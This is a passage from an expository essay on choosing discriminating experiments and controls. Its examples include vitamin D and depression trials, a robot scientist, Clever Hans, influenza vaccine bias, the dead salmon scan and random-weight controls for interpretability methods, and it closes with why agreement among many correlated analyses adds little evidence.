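The weakness of this rule is that it ignores how uncertain the predictions are. A model with little data behind it may predict almost anything at an extreme setting, so a large gap there may mean very little. George Box and William Hill dealt with this in 1967 with a criterion for any number of models. For two models whose predictions $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are equally uncertain, it reduces to

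$$D=P_1P_2\,\frac{(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2}{\sigma^2+s^2},$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the current probabilities of the models, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise and $s^2$ is the variance of each prediction. Box and Hill derived it as an upper limit on the expected drop in entropy, so it is an approximation to Lindley's measure that is easier to calculate.

Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov took on a different problem in 1975, which is that a losing model can often adjust its parameters to fit the new data. Their criterion, T-optimality, treats one model as true and lets the other refit itself as well as it can:

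$$\max_{\xi}\;\min_{\theta_2}\;\sum_i \xi_i\,\bigl[\eta_1(x_i)-\eta_2(x_i,\theta_2)\bigr]^2.$$

Here $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the two models' predictions at setting $x_i$, $\xi_i$ is the share of the measurements taken there, and $\theta_2$ are the second model's adjustable parameters. The best design makes the second model fit as badly as possible, even after its parameters are adjusted to give its best fit.

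Vitamin D research has had a dispute of this kind. Scragg and Sluyter (2021), in *Is There Proof of Extraskeletal Benefits From Vitamin D Supplementation*, report that many early observational studies found that the risk of various diseases fell in a straight line as vitamin D levels rose from below 20 nanomoles per litre to above 100. This suggested that most people would benefit from more vitamin D and encouraged researchers to set up several very large trials. While those trials were running, other studies began to find that risk was raised only below about 50 nanomoles per litre and flat above that.

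A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so measuring risk at only two levels of vitamin D can't show that the true curve bends. That would take at least three levels, such as 20, 50 and 100.

The dispute also affects whom a trial should recruit. Among people whose vitamin D level is already above 50, the straight line predicts that a supplement will help, while the bent curve and the no-effect explanation both predict that it won't. Among people below 50, both curves predict a benefit, so a trial in that group tests whether vitamin D has any effect, not which curve is right.

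### What VITAL-DEP could settle

VITAL-DEP, the trial by Okereke and colleagues, mostly recruited people whose blood vitamin D was above 50 nanomoles per litre (20 nanograms per millilitre). MDedge, a medical news site, reports that about 12% of participants were below that level. Scragg and Sluyter estimate that 14% of people in the larger trial from which the participants came were below it, and only 2% were below 25 nanomoles per litre.

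This was a good test of the straight line, which failed it. Besides the null result for depression, average mood scores changed by almost the same amount in the two groups. The difference was 0.01 points on a 24-point scale, and the researchers considered half a point the smallest change that matters to patients.

The trial was a very poor test of the bent curve. If correcting a deficiency cuts depression by 20%, but only the 12% of participants who were deficient can benefit, the hazard ratio for the whole trial should be about 0.98. A trial with the same precision as the real one would detect a benefit that small only about 6% of the time. In the table above, the probability of a positive trial if vitamin D is the cause would fall from 0.8 to about 0.06, and the expected gain from 0.48 bits to less than 0.001 bits.

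The deficient participants provide some evidence on their own. Scragg and Sluyter report a hazard ratio of 1.25 for depression among those below 50, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.89. By the same method that gave 240 to 1 for the whole trial, this result is about 6 times as probable if the vitamin does nothing as if it cuts depression by 20%. Against a 10% cut, the ratio is only about 2. This is modest evidence against a large benefit from correcting a deficiency, but a small benefit remains possible.

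*From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion* argues that a trial can best test whether correcting a deficiency helps if it enrols people with a documented deficiency or plans in advance to analyse participants by their starting level. Ducki and colleagues describe a trial in early psychosis, DFEND, that came closer to this. About three quarters of its 149 participants had vitamin D levels below 20 nanograms. Supplements raised the treated group's average from 14 to 33 nanograms, while the placebo group stayed at about 16. Psychotic symptoms did not improve. We can't draw conclusions about depression from that result, but nobody can attribute it to the patients already having enough vitamin D.

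Some smaller treatment trials did report a benefit. *Effects of vitamin D supplementation on depression in adult women* found three such trials in women with low vitamin D, though the benefit was in relieving symptoms, not preventing depression.

### Which variable to set

When several variables are involved, researchers also have to choose which one to intervene on. A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, can help them choose. Setting a variable from outside removes the arrows pointing into it and keeps the arrows pointing out. If another variable then changes, the variable they set must be a direct or indirect cause of it. If the other variable stays the same, an arrow to it from the variable they set becomes unlikely, but there could still be an arrow the other way.

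Suppose vitamin D and depression are correlated, but the correlation disappears among people who spend the same amount of time outdoors. Three simple causal graphs fit this pattern equally well. Depression may keep people indoors and so lower their vitamin D. Time outdoors may affect both. Or low vitamin D may make people too weak to go out, and staying indoors may then make them depressed. The last explanation is rather far-fetched, but the correlations alone can't exclude it.

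| Graph | Set time outdoors | Set vitamin D | Relieve depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression → time outdoors → vitamin D | Only vitamin D changes | Nothing else changes | Both others change |
| Vitamin D ← time outdoors → depression | Both others change | Nothing else changes | Nothing else changes |
| Vitamin D → time outdoors → depression | Only depression changes | Both others change | Nothing else changes |
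| Expected gain | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |

The gains are calculated for equally likely graphs and noise-free results. Setting time outdoors gives a different result under each graph, so that one experiment is enough to identify the true graph. A vitamin D trial is the most natural experiment for someone interested in vitamin D, but it is less informative here. It identifies the third graph if that graph is true, but otherwise cannot distinguish between the other two.

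In the mid-2000s, the philosophers Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out how many experiments it takes to find every causal arrow among $N$ variables. If each experiment sets only one variable, $N-1$ experiments are enough for three or more variables, and in the worst case all of them are needed. If an experiment can randomise many variables at once, independently of one another, the number falls to about $\log_2 N+1$. That is 4 experiments instead of 7 for 8 variables, and 11 instead of 1,023 for 1,024 variables.

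The saving is so large because each experiment can test many pairs at once. Researchers can give every variable a different binary number, then run one experiment for each digit position, randomising the variables that have a 1 there. Any two variables differ in at least one position, so in at least one experiment the researchers set one of them and leave the other free. One further round, in which they set nothing, shows which variables are connected.

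These counts assume no hidden common causes, selection or feedback loops, and enough data in each experiment to give a clear answer. With vitamin D, a hidden illness could plausibly be a common cause, so researchers would have to intervene on depression as well. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the same kind of choice into a language-model agent, which keeps several causal models and picks interventions for which they predict different results.

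### A robot that selected experiments

King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, also tested this approach directly in the laboratory. They compared choosing experiments for how well they discriminate between explanations with choosing the cheapest experiment and with choosing at random. Their system, a computer connected to a laboratory robot, had to work out what certain yeast genes do. King, Young and colleagues (2005) explain the method in more detail in *The Robot Scientist Project*.

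The researchers had strains of yeast that each lacked one gene. If the missing gene is needed to make an essential chemical, the strain can't grow on a basic medium, but it may grow if the researchers add that chemical. Each hypothesis the system considered matched a gene to one reaction in the pathway that produces three amino acids. For example, a gene might be needed to turn a compound called chorismate into prephenate, from which yeast makes phenylalanine and tyrosine. Or it might be needed to turn chorismate into anthranilate, from which yeast makes tryptophan. Adding only tryptophan restores growth under the second hypothesis but not the first. Adding all three amino acids restores growth under both, so that experiment wouldn't distinguish them.

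The system estimated the total cost of finishing the job if it began with each possible test $t$:

$$\text{cost}(t)\approx C_t+\bar C\,\bigl[\,p(t)\,J_{+}+(1-p(t))\,J_{-}\bigr].$$

$C_t$ is the price of the test, $\bar C$ is the average price of the other tests, and $p(t)$ is the probability that the yeast grows. $J_{+}$ and $J_{-}$ are roughly the entropies of the hypotheses that would remain after growth and after no growth. They estimate how many more tests the system would need, since a good yes-or-no test removes about one bit of entropy. The system ran the test with the lowest total.

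This strategy identified gene functions more accurately than always picking the cheapest experiment or picking at random, both after the same number of rounds and for the same money. It did as well as the best human scientists who tried the task. It cost a third as much as picking the cheapest experiment each time and a hundredth as much as picking at random.

The threefold saving over picking the cheapest experiment is a better guide to what choosing for discrimination adds than the hundredfold saving over picking at random. Judging by the two ratios, picking the cheapest experiment cost about a thirtieth as much as picking at random, so most of the hundredfold saving came from avoiding expensive chemicals.

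The task also suited the method fairly well, because biologists already understood this pathway and the researchers therefore knew that the list of possible reactions was nearly complete. However, there was about 25% noise in deciding whether yeast had grown. If that means one reading in four was wrong, a test that should have provided one bit of information would provide only 0.19 bits, and the system would need several repeats to make up the difference.

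King and colleagues were then planning a faster robot that could start more than 1,000 experiments a day. Even that robot would need to choose which experiments to run, because testing every gene with every pair of 500 chemicals would take 1.5 billion experiments, or about 4,000 years at that rate.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The true explanation may not be on the list, which was Duhem's second objection. No formula can solve this, because nobody can calculate the predictions of an explanation they haven't thought of. Choosing experiments on which the models disagree can make the problem worse by keeping researchers away from places where all their models agree and are wrong. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, found that an AI agent that closely followed its models' disagreements missed a hidden feature in all 32 trials. A result that is improbable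 under every listed explanation is one warning sign that the list is incomplete. If a well-run trial found that vitamin D greatly increased depression, the researcher in the example should add new explanations to her list before updating the probabilities of those already on it.

Vague predictions are a more common problem. We can't get a probability of 0.8 for a positive trial from "Vitamin D prevents depression" without specifying how large the effect is. If the expected reduction is 5% instead of 20%, a trial as precise as VITAL-DEP would detect it about 14% of the time, and the expected information gain falls from 0.48 bits to 0.02.

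Mulugeta and colleagues calculated that their genetic study had an 80% chance of detecting an 8% reduction in the odds of depression for every 50% increase in vitamin D. But the adjusted association in their survey was a reduction of only 5%. Even if vitamin D had caused all of that reduction, the genetic study would probably have missed it. Its failure to find an effect is therefore much weaker evidence against a causal role for vitamin D than its sample size suggests.

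Cost can also change the ranking. A timing study can sometimes use blood that a cohort has already stored, while a large trial takes years. If the trial in the example cost 20 times as much as the timing study, the timing study would provide about 13 times as much information per pound. The trial may still be the better choice, because some questions, such as whether the tablets work, can't be answered without it.

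Picking the best experiment at each step may not produce the best series of experiments. Suppose a researcher has four possible explanations, A with a probability of one half and B, C and D with one sixth each, and enough money for two of three tests. The first test shows whether A is true, the second separates A and B from C and D, and the third separates A and C from B and D. The first test yields 1 bit of information on average and the others 0.92 each, so if she looks only one step ahead, she will begin with the first. Half the time it will show that A is true, and she will be finished. Otherwise she has three explanations left and one test, and overall there is a one-in-three chance that she ends up with two explanations she can't separate. Running the second and third tests instead would always identify the true explanation.

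King and colleagues point out that finding the cheapest complete series of experiments is, in general, computationally intractable (NP-hard), although programs can find nearly optimal ones in reasonable time. This difficulty matters for a robot with thousands of possible tests, but a research group choosing among four or five studies can list every possible order and compare them.

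## What makes a control decisive?

Researchers can also separate rival explanations within a single study by adding controls. A control is a small discriminating experiment that tests one specific rival explanation. For example, someone who suspects that a thermometer is stuck can put it in ice water and see whether the reading falls.

How much a control can do depends on two probabilities. Let $s$ be the probability that it gives the result the rival predicts if the rival is at work, and $f$ the probability that it gives the same result if the rival isn't. When that result fails to appear,

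$$\text{odds of the rival after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-s}{1-f}.$$

A control is decisive when $s$ is close to 1 and $f$ is close to 0. If $s$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.05, the control cuts the odds of the rival to one nineteenth of what they were. If $s$ is only 0.3 and $f$ is still 0.05, it cuts them by about a quarter.

### What each kind of control tests

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) defines several kinds of control using an imaginary experiment on whether the caffeine in coffee raises blood pressure. The table adapts this example and adds blinding and scrambling.

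| Control | In the coffee experiment | Rival it tests | Result if the rival is right | Result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control | Some people sit quietly and drink nothing | Blood pressure drifts during the session anyway | It changes | It stays the same |
| Positive control | Some people take a drug known to raise blood pressure | The equipment can't register a rise | No rise | A rise |
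| Sham or placebo | Some people drink decaffeinated coffee | The liquid, or something else in coffee, causes the rise | The same rise as with caffeine | A smaller rise or none |
| Blinding | Nobody present knows which cup has caffeine | Expectations cause the difference | The difference disappears | The difference remains |
| Scrambling | The analyst shuffles the records of who had caffeine | The analysis finds differences in any data | A difference still appears | The difference disappears |

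A positive control matters most when the main result is null. Hunter and colleagues describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film. One well on each plate gets an antibiotic known to stop the film completely, and another gets nothing. A new compound's failure means very little if film grows despite the antibiotic, and so does its success if no film grows in the untreated well.

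A sham treatment copies everything about a treatment except the part that supposedly works, and the choice of sham determines which rival explanation it tests. If coffee raises blood pressure more than water does, the cause could be caffeine or another compound in coffee. Comparing coffee with decaffeinated coffee largely rules out the other compounds. In a study of electrical brain stimulation that Hunter and colleagues discuss, one group wore electrodes with no current and another had no treatment. Some untreated people's accuracy still changed, so something besides the stimulation was affecting it. If it affected everyone equally, comparing real with sham stimulation would still be valid, but a simple before-and-after comparison would confuse its effect with that of the stimulation.

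### Clever Hans

In 1904, many people in Berlin believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to tap out answers with his hoof. The rival explanation was that questioners unintentionally gave the answers away. A scientific commission asked the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to investigate, and he compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who didn't (Skeptical Inquirer, 2013).

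Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's account of one of these tests. Von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans to add them. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 sums right. If he could add and was right 90% of the time, the probability of a score that low would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. He would get about three right by stopping at random among ten possible totals.

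On its own, the low score could also mean that Hans was tired or hadn't caught the whispers. Pfungst therefore repeated each sum immediately, this time with the total known to the questioners. Hans usually did well on these repeats, which served as a positive control by showing that he could hear, tap and cooperate. One small flaw was that the known sum always came second, when Hans had already heard the problem once. Alternating the order would have removed that difference.

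Blinding the questioners showed that Hans needed someone who knew the answer, but it didn't show how the answer reached him. To find out, Pfungst had to interfere with a possible signal. FutureLearn, an online course provider, reports that Hans's accuracy fell when the questioner stood farther away, and dropped nearly to zero when the questioner was out of sight. This pointed to a visual cue. Pfungst then watched the questioners and saw their posture and breathing grow tense as Hans tapped, then relax at the correct tap.

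### Deaths before the influenza season

Many observational studies had found that older people who received the influenza vaccine were much less likely to die during the influenza season. These people had already chosen whether to get vaccinated, so they could not be blinded. The obvious rival explanation was that healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated.

*Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson, Jackson and colleagues, 2005) reports a test of that rival explanation in periods when there was little influenza to prevent. The study followed 72,527 people aged 65 or older over eight years. The table gives the relative risk, the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people.

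| | Before the season | During the season | After the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia or influenza | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

If the vaccine fully explained the association, the relative risks before and after the season should be close to 1. Instead, the apparent benefit was largest before influenza arrived. Jackson and colleagues concluded that the bias was large enough to account for the entire association during the season. Reanalyzing the deaths during the season could not have shown this as directly.

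The steady rise from 0.39 to 0.74 also fits the rival explanation. People close to death are unlikely to get vaccinated, so the bias should be strongest soon after vaccination and fade as the frailest people die. If it faded at a constant rate, bias alone would give a relative risk of death of about 0.54 in the middle period, and Jackson and colleagues observed 0.56. For hospital admissions, the same calculation gives 0.83, and they observed 0.82.

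The vaccine may still have been useful. Suppose influenza causes 5% of winter deaths among older people and the vaccine prevents half of those deaths. Total deaths would fall by 2.5%, but the calculation above is uncertain by more than 10% in either direction. CIDRAP's *Fresh doubts, new support for flu shots for seniors* cites a Dutch placebo-controlled trial in which vaccination reduced confirmed influenza by 50% overall and by 23% in people over 70. Lisa Jackson, who led the American study, told NBC New York that older people should keep getting vaccinated.

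The same control can test a statistical adjustment. When Jackson and colleagues adjusted for the diagnoses in people's medical records, the estimates moved further from 1 in all three periods, so the adjustment had not removed the bias. In a later study led by Michael Jackson, the vaccine appeared to cut pneumonia by 40% before the season, but the apparent benefit almost vanished once the researchers accounted for frail and sick people, according to MDedge. They then had good reason to use that adjustment for the season itself.

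### Negative control outcomes and exposures

*Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) explains how this kind of check works in observational research. A negative control outcome is something the exposure cannot affect, such as death before the influenza season in a study of vaccination. A negative control exposure is something that cannot affect the outcome. For example, researchers studying whether smoking during pregnancy lowers birth weight can check whether the father's smoking has a similar association with birth weight. The father shares much of the family's income and habits, but his smoking reaches the baby far less directly.

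The control must share the suspected bias with the main comparison. In logarithms of the relative risk, let $\tau$ be the true effect, $b_Y$ the bias in the main comparison and $b_N$ the bias in the control. Then

$$\text{main association}=\tau+b_Y,\qquad \text{control association}=b_N.$$

To detect a bias, researchers need $b_N$ to differ from zero whenever $b_Y$ does, but to subtract it, they need the two to be equal, an assumption that is much harder to defend. In the influenza data, the periods before and after the season both reveal the bias, but neither can be trusted to correct for it, because they lead to opposite conclusions. Subtracting the bias measured before the season gives a relative risk of 0.56/0.39, or 1.44, as if the vaccine increased deaths by 44%. Subtracting the bias measured after the season gives 0.56/0.74, or 0.76, a 24% reduction.

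Selection or measurement error can also produce an association in the control when the main comparison has no hidden common cause (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023, *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*). Biases in opposite directions can cancel, so that the control shows no association despite them. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* (Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith, 2017) examines a related problem. Suppose mothers underreport their own smoking but report the father's accurately. Random errors in the mothers' answers would tend to weaken the association with their own smoking, so it could look no stronger than the association with the father's, even if only the mother's smoking did harm.

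### The dead salmon

A brain scanner that measures blood flow divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a response. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, wanted to show what happens when researchers don't correct for the number of tests. They scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge the people's emotions. The salmon was already dead when they bought it about an hour before the scan, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*.

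The standard uncorrected analysis found active voxels in the salmon's brain. The rival explanation is chance. A typical human scan has about 130,000 voxels, so a test that gives a false positive once in 1,000 tries should produce around 130 false positives even if no voxel is truly active. One correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 4 in 10 million. When Bennett and colleagues reanalysed the scan with a statistical check for false positives, no active regions remained, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*.

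The salmon is a good control for this fault because nobody can seriously argue that the fish was judging emotions. It would be a poor control for some other faults. Living people breathe and move their heads, sometimes in time with the pictures, and a dead fish doesn't. An analysis that misclassified head movement as brain activity could therefore pass the salmon test.

### Networks with random weights

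Researchers who study neural networks can build a closer control by copying a network and replacing only its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, with random ones. If a method for explaining the network produces the same explanation for the copy, that explanation can't reflect anything the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues applied this control to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's answer. They randomised the weights all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer with the others left intact, and compared the maps before and after. They also retrained networks on images with shuffled labels. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts. Their maps looked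 convincing because they picked out features of the image.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read information such as parts of speech from a language model's internal activity. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the probe on those labels too. A probe that does well on arbitrary labels can memorise words, so its success with parts of speech may not show much about the model. Hewitt and Liang recommended looking at the gap between the probe's scores on the real and arbitrary labels.

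Researchers have recently turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They hope each item, or latent, corresponds to one concept the model uses. To score a latent, they often ask one language model to describe the text that activates it, then ask a language model to predict from that description which other text will activate it.

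In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random networks. One plausible reason is that a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of them. A measure of that range distinguished the trained networks from the random ones.

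*SAEBench* (2025) found that autoencoders for a trained network did much better than those for a random network on most tests that used known labels, only slightly better on automated descriptions, and worse on one test of targeted changes. High description scores are weak evidence of learned concepts, because random networks often get them too, but it would be wrong to conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing.

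Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly randomised autoencoders came close to a fully trained one on automated description (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). An edit succeeds if, for example, the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

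The closest match generally came from a version that was only partly random. Its dictionary directions started at random but could each turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which leaves considerable room to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, the share of activity that one type of autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another type's editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The stricter control therefore separated learned from random directions on those two measures, but not on concept detection, where both versions scored 0.70 in one setting. As in the salmon example, there are so many candidates (more than 70,000 latents) that some will match a concept by chance.

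Korznikov and colleagues also ran what amounts to a positive control. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features and checked whether autoencoders could recover them. In the more realistic version, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

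Some measures pass these checks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations on two sets of labelled images. Scores that match latents to human labels were clearly lower without training, while another published score barely changed. A lab could use the same comparison to test an automated research system's claim to have found concepts inside a model.

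### How controls mislead

Some controls would give much the same result whichever explanation is true. In one control, Heap and colleagues replaced every word with fresh random noise, and the description scores fell almost to chance. A researcher who used only that control would have concluded that the scores detect learned concepts, but networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, scored well above it. In the influenza study, hay fever before the season would have been a poor control outcome for the same reason. Frailty probably has little effect on hay fever, so vaccinated and unvaccinated people would have had similar rates of it whether or not frail people were avoiding the vaccine.

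Some controls change more than the supposed cause. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to saliency maps. A map could then change because of the noise, even if the method reveals nothing about what the network learned. Heap and colleagues reduced a similar problem by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. These weights gave results closer to the trained network's than the original weights before training did, possibly because the original weights were very different in size from the trained ones.

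A control's result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the random-weight test with images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both ordinary and guided backpropagation passed. When an image has one main object, a good explanation and a simple outline of the object can look similar, so the original test was probably less informative about these methods than it seemed.

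A control can be worthless if it is chosen after its result is known. Suppose a researcher tries five possible controls, each with a 60% chance of revealing a real bias, and reports whichever looks cleanest. If their errors are independent, at least one will miss the bias about 92% of the time. The reported clean result is then almost as likely with the bias as without it, so it hardly changes the odds that the bias is present. Bots and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, advise researchers to state before the analysis which bias they are looking for and in which direction they expect it.

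Finally, a control may have too little data to detect a bias. With a hundredth as many people, the influenza study would have had about an 18% chance of detecting the bias it found in deaths before the season. The 95% confidence interval around 0.39 would have run from about 0.07 to 2.3, and a careless reader might have taken that as evidence that the groups were equally healthy. To show that bias doesn't account for the main result, a control needs an interval narrow enough to exclude a bias as large as the association it is checking, here a relative risk of 0.56.

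The problem also affects researchers who use random controls to set a threshold. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which tests interpretability methods on language models deliberately trained to have particular traits, reports an attempt to estimate noise levels from seven control scores. Some of the estimates were above all seven scores, and others were below several of them. A new result that is no different from the controls still has a 1 in 8 chance of beating all seven by luck. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 takes 19 controls.

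## Why does agreement among many analyses change belief so little?

Besides adding controls, researchers often check a result by asking other people to analyse the same data. If ten more teams analysed the UK Biobank records and all found that people with low vitamin D are more often depressed, we could be fairly sure that the original team had not botched its statistics. But depression could still be causing the low vitamin D by keeping people indoors.

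A shared flaw is an error in the data, instrument or assumptions that all the analyses use. Even an unlikely shared flaw sharply limits how much evidence agreement can provide, as a small calculation shows.

### A model of a shared flaw

Suppose each analysis supports a claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, there is a 0.2 probability that the data have a flaw that affects every analysis and makes the claim look true, so each analysis still supports it with probability 0.9. Without the flaw, each analysis supports the false claim by mistake with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented, but none is extreme.

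The likelihood ratio from a single supporting analysis is 0.9 divided by 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.9/0.22, which is about 4.1. For $n$ supporting analyses it is

$$\frac{0.9^n}{0.2\times 0.9^n+0.8\times 0.05^n}=\frac{1}{0.2+0.8\,(1/18)^n}.$$

Two agreeing analyses multiply the odds by 4.9, and adding more can never raise that factor to 5, which is 1 divided by the probability of the shared flaw. If a shared flaw were impossible, each analysis would multiply the odds by 18, and two would multiply them by 324.

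A false claim can win support through the flaw or through an analyst's mistake, and a second analysis greatly reduces only the chance of a mistake. After one analysis, the 0.22 in the denominator consists of 0.18 from the flaw and 0.04 from an analyst's mistake. After two, the flaw still contributes 0.162, but the chance that both analysts made a mistake is down to 0.002. A third analysis would mostly check for a mistake that is already very unlikely after the second.

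Now add one control that detects the flaw 95% of the time when it is there and passes 95% of the time when it isn't. If the flaw is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, one supporting analysis and a passed control give

$$\frac{0.9\,(0.2\times 0.05+0.8\times 0.95)}{0.2\times 0.9\times 0.05+0.8\times 0.05\times 0.95}=\frac{0.693}{0.047}\approx 14.7.$$

If the control fails, the same calculation gives 0.207/0.173, or about 1.2, so the supporting analysis provides almost no evidence. The last column of the table assumes even starting odds.

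| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting analysis | 4.1 | 80% |
| Two supporting analyses | 4.9 | 83% |
| Any number of supporting analyses | Below 5 | Below 84% |
| One supporting analysis, one that doesn't support | 1.6 | 62% |
| One supporting analysis, control passed | 14.7 | 94% |
| One supporting analysis, control failed | 1.2 | 54% |
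| Two supporting analyses, control passed | 62 | 98% |

Someone who has one supporting analysis and can run only one more check should choose the control. Its expected information gain is about 0.15 bits, compared with 0.02 for a second analysis. A second analysis becomes much more useful once the control has passed, because an analyst's mistake is then the main worry again. It then raises the ratio from 14.7 to 62, compared with 4.1 to 4.9 without the control.

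The model assumes that analysts make their mistakes independently and that a flaw never hides a true claim. It also assumes that the flaw makes analyses support a false claim as often as they would support a true one, and the ceiling depends on this last assumption. If the flaw made each analysis support a false claim with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, five agreeing analyses would give a ratio of about 38. With the weaker flaw, at least one of the five would probably fail to support a false claim, so agreement among all five would be evidence against the flaw. Agreement is therefore much stronger evidence when a suspected flaw would affect the analyses differently than when it would affect them equally.

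### Counting correlated estimates

When analyses produce numbers instead of verdicts, statisticians describe the same problem with correlation. If $n$ estimates are equally precise and every pair of them has errors with correlation $r$, their average is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, 29 estimates are worth 1.9 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth 2.0. The limit is $1/r$.

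Each estimate can be treated as the truth plus an error shared by all the analyses and an error of its own. The shared error, which includes the luck of which people were sampled, makes up a proportion $r$ of the total error variance. Averaging cancels the separate errors but not the shared one. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the error from each analyst's own choices has a standard deviation of 0.05, so that $r$ is 0.8. One hundred analyses would cluster closely, and treating them as independent would give their average a standard error of 0.005, when the true figure is about 0.10, twenty times as large.

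The analysts can't detect a shared error by comparing their results, because it moves all the results together. For a given amount of shared error, analyses that agree more closely are also more highly correlated.

### What many-analyst studies measure

In a many-analyst study, separate analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data. In an early example, published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not (recounted in Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*).

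In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) did the same with brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. They gave 70 teams nine yes-or-no hypotheses to test about which regions were active. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, no two teams prepared the images in the same way, and this affected both their results and their conclusions.

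*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to explain such differences. The organisers gave 73 teams an international survey and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some judged two measures of immigration separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12. The organisers catalogued the choices behind 1,253 statistical models. After they accounted for the choices made by at least three teams and for the researchers' expertise and beliefs, 95.2% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

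Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about a financial market. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, report that the differences between teams were about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a typical analysis. If these two sources of uncertainty are equal and independent, a confidence interval that includes both should be about 40% wider than the one a single team publishes.

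The spread in these studies comes partly from the methods teams chose and partly from what they chose to measure. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that Breznau and colleagues in effect tested several hypotheses, because the teams could choose between measures of immigration and among six outcomes, from pensions to housing. Immigration might well reduce support for one policy and not another. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, welcome the call for careful specification but say they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a stated hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. These points seem compatible to me, because the spread is a fair measure of how much a reader should distrust one team's answer to a loosely worded question, but it overstates how much analysts would disagree about a precise one.

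Whatever its sources, the spread in results doesn't reveal errors that all the teams share. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, pooling such results usually starts from the assumption that every team's procedure is correct. Even if all 73 immigration teams had agreed, a tendency for immigrants to settle in countries with particular welfare policies could have misled them all.

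### Hormone therapy and heart disease

A shared flaw can also affect studies that collect their own data. By the early 1990s, dozens of observational studies had compared women who took hormones after menopause with women who didn't. Meir Stampfer and Graham Colditz pooled them in 1991 and estimated that women taking oestrogen had 0.56 times the risk of coronary heart disease (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.61). Many doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect the heart.

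The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, then randomised 16,608 women to combined oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease, published in 2002, was 1.29, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63. A companion trial of oestrogen alone found no clear increase or decrease in risk.

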